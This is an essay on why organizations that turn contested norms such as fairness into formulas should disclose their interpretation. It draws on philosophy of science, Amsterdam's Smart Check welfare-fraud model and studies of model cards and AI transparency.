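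Schroeder's *Democratic Values* gives an example from the Global Burden of Disease Study, an influential survey of the world's health. In 1996 its scientists announced that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11% of the global burden of disease. They had given future losses of health less weight than present ones, and the middle years of life more weight than infancy or old age. Without those two value choices, the psychiatric share falls from 10.5% to 5.6%.

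But reasonable interpretations sometimes agree. According to Alexandrova, the best measures of child well-being are meant to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, which are good according to all the major theories of well-being. Bell and colleagues found that fairness criteria can also agree, at least approximately. With a ten-point threshold, the hiring tool meets all four criteria that apply to it.

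When every reasonable interpretation gives the same verdict, leaving out the interpretation does little harm. But Alder has to run the other tests to know that they agree, and the employer cannot know unless Alder reports it, which takes one sentence. Schroeder describes the same difficulty in science. The findings that the planet is warming and that vaccines prevent measles do not depend on scientists' values in any interesting way, but non-experts have no clear way to tell them from findings that do.

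The agreement may also be temporary. Suppose Alder and Birch both adopt the ten-point threshold and advertise the tool as fair. Next year 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 50 men and only 32 women are qualified. The tool recommends 36 of the qualified men and 24 of the qualified women, plus four unqualified people of each sex. The rates among qualified applicants are still 72% and 75%, so Alder's claim remains true. The overall rates are now 40% and 28%, so Birch's claim is false. The vendors had used the same sentence about the same tool to promise their customers different things.

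### When the audience already knows the meaning

A law or a convention can fix what a word means. A dealer who says that a tyre has a legal tread need not state the minimum depth, which anyone can look up. A statistician who calls an estimate unbiased need not explain the term to another statistician. A vendor that tells an employment lawyer its tool passes the four-fifths rule has specified a formula and a threshold, but not whether it pooled the results for different jobs.

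Such a convention only helps people who know it, and no convention settles what "fair" means to the general public. Even specialists can pick the wrong meaning, as in the encyclopedia entry that misdefined ProPublica's false positive rate. A speaker therefore has to consider what the audience will understand. Similarly, under US law, whether an advertising claim is deceptive depends partly on how a reasonable consumer would interpret it.

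Some speakers do not realize that they have chosen a meaning. Alexandrova calls this danger inattention, and quotes a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alder's engineers may think the same about their formula. If so, they are careless rather than dishonest, but the employer still ends up with the same false belief. Alexandrova thinks that presenting findings about well-being or health without stating the value assumptions behind them misuses the authority of science.

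She distinguishes inattention from imposition, in which scientists use a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. To guard against both, she proposes three rules:

- Make the value assumptions in methods and measures explicit, and acknowledge that there are alternatives. Sometimes a sentence in the methods section is enough.
- Check whether the finding holds under the rival conceptions.
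- If it doesn't, consult the people concerned, including those whom the research is likely to affect.

As an example of consultation, she describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures of national well-being gave a complete picture. The final measure combined happiness and life satisfaction with life expectancy and education.

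The argument from honesty supports the first rule, and the second where checking is easy, but not the third. If Alder states its criterion clearly, it misleads no one, even if it chose the criterion without consulting anyone. Employers and applicants might still complain that Alder had imposed its values on them, but their complaint would be about who should choose the criterion.

### Whether openness can mislead

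The best-known philosophical challenge to the third premise is Stephen John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). John uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that demands for these virtues can be dangerous.

*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) describes John's account of why people accept what an expert tells them. They assume that a claim deserves acceptance if it meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for experts to make only such claims. Climate sceptics usually accept the standards but doubt the institutions. Many people judge the institutions by a false picture of how good scientists behave, so they may misread whatever the scientists reveal.

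John's main example is the release of climate scientists' private emails in 2009. One scientist had written about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many readers thought the emails revealed fraud, but closer inspection found nothing like it. John concludes that experts may sometimes simplify, or hide uncertainty, to bring people to a true belief that they need. He calls this "well-leading", in contrast to misleading.

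Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, discusses John's artificial example of a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack of wolves is attacking. The townsfolk are wrong about the number of wolves, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger and come to save them.

Alder could adapt this argument. Suppose its tool treats applicants better than the recruiters it would replace do. An employer who thinks a fair tool must pass every test learns that this one fails on selection rates. The employer therefore keeps the recruiters, and applicants are treated worse. By saying only that the tool is fair, Alder would have led the employer to a better decision.

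Moore answers that well-leading cannot work if the speaker admits to it, that it works only on people who already trust the speaker, and that it is likely to damage trust further where they don't. Figdor adds that well-leading breaks John's own rule against "wishful speaking", in which experts promote poorly established claims for some purpose other than knowledge. John forbids this because it treats people's beliefs as mere means. In Figdor's view the shepherd does the same, since the real purpose of the lie is to save the sheep. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position and argues that trust is the basis of experts' duties to communicate openly.

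John's argument is even weaker for contested norms. The shepherd knows that the sheep are in danger, and the townsfolk would agree if they saw the wolf. But two people can know every figure about the hiring tool and still disagree about whether it is fair, so Alder cannot claim to be leading the employer to a truth they would both recognize. It would be getting the employer to adopt Alder's values, and would profit from doing so. Figdor also reports that John accepts honesty as the default, so even on John's view Alder would need a special reason to withhold its criterion.

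Employers might still misunderstand the disclosure. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news increases trust while openness about bad news reduces it. It proposes correcting the public's belief that science is infallible. Alder could similarly explain why fairness criteria conflict. Silence has risks too. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust erodes when people suspect that someone is withholding information "for their own good". That is an ethical argument rather than an experiment, though Hicks and Lobato found no evidence of a general loss of trust when scientists disclosed their values.

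An employer doesn't have to interpret the disclosure alone. Moore points out that people usually judge experts through others they trust, such as elected representatives, journalists and campaigners. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about medical research to scrutinize it on behalf of the wider community. An auditor or a trade union could do the same for people who don't know what a false positive rate is, but only if Alder discloses its criterion.

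Moore also discusses an objection from the economist Andrea Prat. Prat argues that investors get worse results when they ask fund managers to explain their strategies than when they judge them by yearly returns, because managers who have to explain themselves do what looks sensible to investors instead of what they think will work. Vendors who have to publish a fairness criterion might likewise choose the one that is easiest to defend in public. But investors can compare returns without knowing a manager's strategy, while an employer who wants to judge Alder by its results must first know which results count as fair.

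### Disclosures that readers can use

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about whether scientists should disclose their values. Heather Douglas argues that moral and social values may help scientists decide when evidence is strong enough, but may not take the place of evidence. For example, a regulator can reasonably warn that a drug may cause heart attacks on less evidence than it would want for a mild side effect. *Tensions Among Ideals* (Rolin 2021) calls this the indirect role of values, and calls using values in place of evidence the direct role.

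Douglas wants experts to make such judgments explicit. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen recounts Douglas's example of US climate policy in the 2000s, when the Bush administration argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Scientists who recommended mandatory action had accepted a lower standard of evidence. Douglas considers that legitimate but thinks they should explain what standard they used and why.

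Kevin Elliott, who has also argued for disclosing values, emphasizes what readers can do with the information. A city manager planning for floods might want to prepare for the worst case, or to make cheaper plans based on what is merely plausible. She can choose the right projections only if the climate modelers disclose the values behind theirs. Elliott and a colleague suggest that scientists should enable readers to "backtrack", or work out what the results might have been under other values.

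Schroeder doubts that this is feasible in general. He argues that disclosure increases trust only if readers understand how a value choice affected the result, what else the scientists could have chosen, and what difference that would have made. Readers can understand this when a researcher explains that a study counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than sexual misconduct, but not when many choices interact. Schroeder has identified more than ten value choices that influenced the Global Burden of Disease Study. In such cases, disclosure "doesn't amount to much more than a warning" and often gives readers a reason for distrust.

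Alder's choice of criterion is one of the simple cases, since an employer can understand two pairs of percentages. A safety threshold can be simple too. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health and is deciding whether to use a pesticide in her garden. A study has classified the pesticide as safe, but she may reasonably want to know whether it would still count as safe under her lower tolerance for risk. She can check this if the study gives both the threshold and the measured risk.

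The census experiment by Simson and colleagues is more like the disease study, because nobody could predict the effect of a dozen interacting decisions from a list of them. The developer would also have to report how the verdict changes as those decisions change.

Schroeder's criticism is about whether disclosure makes science trustworthy. Preventing a false belief is a less ambitious goal, and a warning can achieve it without making the science trustworthy. If Alder's disclosure makes an employer less confident, the employer may have been too confident before.

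Where a disclosure appears also matters. The scientists behind the disease study published figures without the two value choices, on page 281 of a volume of the report, but according to Schroeder they never qualified their prominent claims about mental illness. Metzen distinguishes mere transparency, which is making information available, from publicity, which is communicating it so that the intended audience can understand and assess it without much difficulty. Accountability, at its mildest, means the audience can also object and the speaker must respond. Alder's duty not to mislead requires publicity. If Alder prints "fair" on the front page and puts its formula in an appendix that employers never open, employers will keep the same false belief.

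### Where the explaining can stop

Suppose Alder now writes that its tool is fair because it recommends qualified men and women at rates within five points of each other. A reader may ask what "qualified" means. Alder replies that it means a good rating from a supervisor, and the reader asks what counts as good. Every explanation uses words that someone could interpret in several ways, so if honesty required speakers to explain every word, nobody could make an honest claim.

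Alexandrova confronts a related regress in her reply to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. In 1961 Nagel distinguished two kinds of judgment. Someone who appraises a thing endorses an ideal and judges whether the thing meets it. Someone who estimates judges only how far the thing has the features that the ideal specifies. Nagel thought scientists could confine themselves to estimating. Alexandrova puts the proposal in this form:

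If T is operationalized as O, then C.

T is the value-laden term, O is the measure and C is the finding. Alder's disclosure has the same form: if fairness means similar recommendation rates for qualified men and women, the tool is fair.

She objects that this does not remove the value judgments, since somebody still has to choose O. Researchers could report a finding for every conception of well-being, but the list would have to include knowledge of God and meditative states, and shortening it would also be a value judgment. Researchers face more such choices as they work. Those who define well-being as authentic happiness need an account of authenticity, and those who study children need a view of healthy parental involvement.

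This is a good reason to deny that a disclosure can make a claim value-free. But Alder only has to prevent false beliefs, and the premises of the argument from honesty suggest that it can leave a term unexplained if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, if its audience already shares a meaning, or if explaining the term further would be worse than the misunderstanding this would prevent.

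By this standard, Alder should explain what it meant by "qualified". Suppose supervisors rate people from 1 to 5, and Alder counted only those rated 4 or 5 as qualified. If it also counted those rated 3, there might be 60 qualified men and 60 qualified women, and the tool might recommend 39 of the men (65%) and 32 of the women (53%). The gap would then be 12 points, and the tool would fail. Alder's records might also start in January or in April, but few readers need to know which if the gap is about three points either way.

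How much Alder should disclose depends on the reader, because an auditor may need details that would only confuse a job applicant. Alder doesn't have to anticipate every question if it also offers the accountability Metzen describes. It can publish the interpretive choices that change the verdict and name someone who will answer questions about the rest.

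## Who may settle what a contested norm means

The argument from honesty applies only to people who make claims. Suppose the law forbids a city to discriminate when it checks welfare applications. The city's data scientists pick a fairness formula, build a checking tool around it and tell nobody. They have misled no one, because they made no claims. But a few employees have decided what "discriminate" means for every applicant, and the applicants cannot object because they don't know about the decision.

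The argument from legitimacy starts from this complaint. Here, a decision is legitimate if people who would have decided differently still have good reason to accept it.

1. Whoever turns a contested public norm into a measurable rule decides a public question, because the choice of rule favors some people over others.
2. The people whom such a decision affects have a claim to reasons that they can assess.
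3. Nobody can assess a choice without knowing that someone made it.

Therefore the decision-maker should disclose the interpretation and the reasons for it.

This duty applies to an organization that says nothing about fairness. It also requires more than honesty, since a vendor could name a criterion without defending it and still not mislead its customers.

An engineer might reject the first premise, saying that the legislature decided the public question and the engineer only carries out the decision. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this the technical view and replies that it works only where people already agree on what fairness is. Where they disagree, each formula serves someone's interests. A judge who uses a risk score wants to know how often its warnings are correct, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants a low chance of being wrongly flagged. The COMPAS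 dispute showed that one score may not satisfy both. Wong adds the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.

### Reasons that the people affected can assess

An applicant has no reason to accept a city's formula just because the city's consultants always use it. Political philosophers who follow John Rawls hold that people with power over others should justify their rules by "public reason", principles that all reasonable citizens could share. Wong notes that Binns had already applied this ideal to algorithms. Under it, a welfare office could appeal to equal treatment or to the harm of a needless investigation, but not to a religious doctrine about who deserves charity.

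Public reason rules out some bad justifications, but it seldom determines which formula to use. For example, supporters of equal error rates and supporters of equal predictive value can both appeal to equality without mentioning a private doctrine.

Wong therefore proposes a procedure called "accountability for reasonableness", which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care. Even the richest countries cannot pay for every treatment, and people disagree about which patients should come first. Daniels and Sabin did not look for a principle that would settle this. They asked what process would give a patient good reason to accept a refusal as fair. Wong sees the same problem in algorithmic fairness, where arithmetic rather than a limited budget prevents anyone from satisfying every reasonable claim. The procedure has four conditions:

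- **Publicity:** the decision-maker publishes the decision and the rationale for it.
- **Relevance:** the rationale rests on evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- **Regulation:** a public authority makes sure that the other conditions hold.

Disclosing an interpretation is part of the publicity condition. Wong strengthens that condition to require a plain-language account of what the algorithm does to people and which groups gain or lose. If a company cannot give one, its use of the algorithm is illegitimate. Wong thinks Northpointe met the basic condition when it published and defended its fairness measure for COMPAS, though only after ProPublica criticized the tool.

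The relevance condition is harder to apply because Daniels and Sabin do not define "fair-minded". Wong prefers a replacement by the philosopher Badano, under which decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. They therefore focus on whoever has the strongest complaint. With risk scores, that could be the harmless defendant whom a court detains because of a false alarm, or the victim of someone whom it released. People who disagree about fairness are likely to disagree about which complaint is stronger.

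Wong also explains that a vote would not be enough, because it adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or respond to them. One research team took this approach when it asked crowdworkers which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use and designed the algorithm to fit their answers. By the same standard, a city that published only its formula, without its reasons, would fall short.

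In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), Loi, Ferrario and Viganò are more specific about what to publish. They treat an algorithm as something people designed for a purpose, and argue that its designers should disclose the goal, the measure of success, and the evidence that the algorithm succeeds by that measure. A welfare office, for example, would state that its tool should find faulty applications while spreading needless investigations evenly, give its formula for "evenly", and publish the results. It could do this even if nobody could follow how the model reached a particular score.

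### How an organization's reading becomes the law

Others may adopt an organization's private interpretation of a norm. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose book *Working Law* (2016) sums up decades of research, studied what happened after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it precisely. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and opened equal-opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply. Courts increasingly accepted them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law regulates help determine what it means.

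A fairness formula could gain authority in the same way. Suppose most hiring vendors pool their results across jobs because the pooled figures look better. Auditors copy the method, and a judge later treats it as normal practice. Pooling would become part of what the law means, although no legislator had chosen it. (The bodies that write technical standards under the EU's AI Act may acquire similar influence.) If vendors had to disclose their method, critics could challenge it before it became standard practice.

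In Edelman's history, the employers' policies and offices impressed the courts partly because they were highly visible. A published fairness criterion could likewise become a symbol of compliance that nobody examines, which is a reason to combine the publicity condition with appeals and regulation, as Daniels and Sabin do.

### The case for leaving terms open

Some agreements last because nobody spells them out. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people can accept an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases, and can agree on a particular result while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Legislators with opposed views of equality can all vote for a law against discrimination. They avoid a dispute over first principles, so no side has to lose it, and later generations can work out details that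 nobody could foresee. Requiring an AI system's developers to state how they interpreted such a norm might reopen the dispute.

This is a good argument for legislators, who can leave a word's meaning open, but not for developers, because software needs a formula. Once the tool is running, someone has chosen a meaning, and secrecy only prevents people from learning what it is and who chose it.

Sunstein's point still limits how much justification anyone should demand. One official may support equal error rates to protect innocent people and another to protect the city from lawsuits. They can publish the formula and the harm it should prevent without agreeing on a theory of justice. Sunstein is also more favorable to explicit choices in his later work. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) lists him among the writers who think algorithms usefully expose trade-offs that would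 otherwise go unstated.

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt suggested in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that when a society has to ration something people need to survive, any criterion will violate a value it holds dear. Societies therefore often disguise the choice, for example by giving it to a jury-like body that does not explain its decisions. An official who announces which lives to save, and why, weakens the belief that every life is priceless.

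Kidney dialysis, one of their subjects, also shows the harm concealment can do. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients would receive the scarce treatment, and it considered their standing in the community. Many people were appalled when the press described how the committee worked. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone with kidney failure. Publicity was only one cause, and the program proved expensive. But if people had not known about the rationing, they could not have objected to the criteria or asked for more machines.

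Concealment also tends to comfort people the decision does not harm. The objection to disclosure is strongest where nothing can relieve the shortage and the people at risk would rather not know the criterion. Few uses of AI in hiring or welfare meet both conditions, since an employer or a city can change the formula or stop using the tool.

### Remedies that no formula contains

Green also objects, but wants more public control rather than less. If a court discloses that it chose equal predictive value over equal error rates, the public may assume these were the only options. Green argues that researchers who study risk scores encourage this assumption by taking for granted that a court must either detain or release defendants, and asking only how to sort them.

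By ProPublica's figures, a version of COMPAS that perfectly predicted new arrests would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. It would make no errors, so its error rates and predictive values would be equal for both groups. Its developer could disclose everything and have done nothing wrong. But courts that followed it would still jail Black defendants more often, because of differences in risk that Green attributes to past and present discrimination.

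Green proposes two kinds of remedy outside the formula. Governments can reduce the difference in risk itself through education, welfare and housing. They can also change what happens to people with high scores, by offering them support or detaining fewer people. Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. The public should therefore decide both whether to use an algorithm and which fairness measure it should meet. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, likewise argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

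The objection shows that disclosing a formula is not enough to make a decision legitimate, but it is not a reason to keep the formula secret. Green cites ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS as the kind of evaluation that can help reformers make their case. A disclosure could also list the alternatives the decision-maker rejected, including doing without the tool. Green may still be right that debates about formulas take attention away from larger reforms.

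### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested many of these ideas when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, in a country that had bad experiences with such systems. The national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved an algorithm and led the cabinet to resign in 2021. A court also stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains.

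The fullest account of Amsterdam's Smart Check is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about a welfare applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants had found nothing wrong, so officials hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them better.

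The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies the formula as the "false positive share", which divides the wrongly flagged members of a group by all the applicants in it. The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
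|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's choice) | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure reflected the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. An applicant could understand that reason and dispute it, as the legitimacy argument requires.

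That reason does not explain why the city preferred the false positive share to the false positive rate, and the difference matters. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7% to match the Dutch share, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, against 26% of the Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant could reasonably have preferred equal false positive rates. But "an equal burden of wrongful investigation" describes both measures, and even Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the city's measure the false positive rate.

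### Who had a say

Pulitzer Center reports that the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, whose 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, represent people on welfare. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. But in March 2022, after three meetings, the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

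The city went ahead anyway. It told the elected city council about the project only in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. IJmker later said that politicians had never settled questions such as "What is bias?"

So the people most affected had a voice, but they used it to reject the project rather than to choose between formulas. This fits Green's objection closely. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a question that the city could not have answered by choosing a fairness measure for Smart Check. He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

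Other arrangements could give outsiders more weight. The normative advice commission that produced *Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination* included academics, an alderman and people from two ombudsman offices. Such a panel can be independent of the team that builds the model, but someone still has to authorize its members to decide for everybody else.

### What the pilot found

Before the pilot, the first model had wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the gaps in false discovery rates between Dutch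 and non-Dutch applicants and in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people both grew substantially.

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

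Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, and a higher one could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

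### What openness changed

Amsterdam's openness let outsiders test its work. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them at once, which was unusual. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts how Rotterdam officials had released key information about a similar system by accident. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this was the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of.

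The tests showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had not checked for this, and outsiders could hardly have found it without access to the model. But the journalists published their findings in 2025, long after the pilot had ended, so their scrutiny did not protect anyone from the model.

They also had to trust the city to run the tests correctly, and staff who repeated some of the analysis could not fully reproduce the earlier results. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency creates this kind of dependence on officials and experts even though it promises to empower citizens. This dependence is still better than ignorance, since Lighthouse Reports could compare the totals with the city's internal reports and found that the two largely agreed.

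The city's own monitoring did more than outside scrutiny to end the pilot. Because officials had chosen a measure beforehand, they could not easily switch to a more flattering one when the results came in. Groot Wassink's remark also suggests he expected to have to defend the results in public. This is modest evidence that a stated criterion can restrain the people who chose it. Amsterdam may have been an easy case, since its officials wanted to avoid another scandal.

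The city's public summaries are much less informative than the documents it gave to journalists. In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, the city marks Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not name a fairness measure or report the pilot's results. The summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with valuable input on the algorithm's design and use, but omits that the council wanted to stop the experiment. A resident who relied on these two summaries would not learn which definition of fairness the city had used, that the model had failed by that definition, or that the people it was meant to serve had opposed it.

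The city's openness about its algorithm also did not extend to its caseworkers. It went back to relying on them after the pilot, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The legitimacy argument applies to caseworkers as much as to a model, since someone still has to decide what counts as treating applicants fairly. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their investigation.

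## What a disclosure should contain, and what model documentation contains now

Amsterdam's register entry left out the fairness measure, but AI developers have had a template that could include one since 2018, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues) proposed that a one- to two-page record, called a model card, accompany every released model. The card covers what the model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. The idea came partly from the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components.

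### What goes into a model card

The template has nine sections. These are the parts that bear most on interpretation:

| Part of the card | What the developer should state | What the developer can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | Which measures the card reports, and why the developer chose them over others | How large a gap between groups would be unacceptable |
| Decision thresholds | The cutoff for a positive prediction, and the reason for it | The point at which the model fails a fairness test |
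| Factors | Which groups and conditions the developer compared, and why | Whether the results pool different jobs, employers or years |
| Evaluation data | The datasets, why the developer chose them, and how it prepared them | Whether the recorded outcome is a good measure of what matters |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them | Which conception of fairness or harm the developer accepts |

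The term "decision threshold" is easy to misread. For the hiring tool, it means the score above which the tool recommends an applicant. Alder calls a tool unfair if the gap exceeds five percentage points, but that is a different threshold, and Alder could complete the whole card without mentioning it.

The most useful part of the template is the request for reasons. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers of yes-or-no classifiers list all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized. In a surveillance system, for example, the operators may want few misses, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. But the template has no place to state which law or policy the model is supposed to satisfy, who chose the measures, or whether they chose them before seeing the results.

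Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs and gives four error rates by age and gender. The rates show that the model does badly with older men, many of whom it wrongly labels as smiling. Mitchell and colleagues also disclose that annotators judged gender and age from appearance. They note that equality on these error rates matches several definitions of fairness, but they do not endorse one. That is reasonable because the card does not claim that the model is fair, but a vendor that advertises a tool as fair would have to state which definition it used and whether the tool meets it.

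The other card is for a classifier of toxic comments. It defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Anyone who thinks a politely worded slur is worse than a rude joke can object to that definition. The card also lists five values behind the classifier: community, transparency, inclusivity, privacy and topic-neutrality. It links only privacy to a design decision (the model ignores a user's history), so a reader can't tell what difference the other four values made.

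Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubted that standardization would soon prevent misleading cards, and also recommended outside audits.

### Cards for general-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose models publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. The one for Anthropic's Claude 4 models has 122 pages, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That card devotes 36 pages to the most severe risks and 29 to assessing the model's alignment. System cards mostly report tests, whereas the original model card compared results across groups of people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on disallowed content, mental health, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

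The original template suits these models poorly. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template does not prescribe how developers should link each ability they test to the benchmark, prompts and scoring they used. Readers need those details to interpret a reported number, as with the attack success rates discussed earlier.

A general-purpose model also has uses that its developer can't foresee. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against setting fair outcomes for such models in advance, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. It recommends that companies supplying a model disclose whom they supply, and that companies building it into products test it where people use it. Under this division, OpenAI cannot decide what fair hiring means for an employer that builds a screening tool on one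 of its models, so the employer has to state its own interpretation. But only OpenAI can explain what it means when it claims that a model is politically objective.

### What developers fill in

In 2024 Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. *MetaGAI* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that quality varied widely and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another collection, where the sections on safety, ethics and performance measures added almost nothing to the cards' completeness. Developers would normally explain how they interpreted a norm in those sections.

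*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) seems to contradict this, since more than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards in its sample included evaluation measures. The studies probably differ in which cards they sampled and what they counted as filled in.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific content. The researchers searched the cards for keywords on each kind of risk and found terms related to harmful bias or homogenization for 183 models. The other 63% had no card that recognizably mentioned the subject.

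A model card may mention bias without saying how the developers interpreted it. A keyword search cannot distinguish a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" from a full account of what counted as harmful and how often it occurred. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often consist of such warnings, with no test procedure or observed failures. They also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered, so demand from users does not seem to have pushed developers to explain more.

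The largest companies do somewhat better. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. These are the results most relevant to claims about safety:

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
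|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Thresholds that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

At least three companies therefore disclosed risk thresholds without publishing, at release, the results to compare with them. None of the 100 indicators covers the measures a company considered and rejected, so a company could get a perfect score without explaining its interpretations.

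The index also shows why a measure's definition matters. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies. Part of the decline also reflects a real loss of openness, since AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. Readers can roughly separate the two causes because Wan and colleagues publish all their indicators and explain what they changed.

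Individual test scores often come with even less explanation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Some of these details may exist in documents outside the database. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

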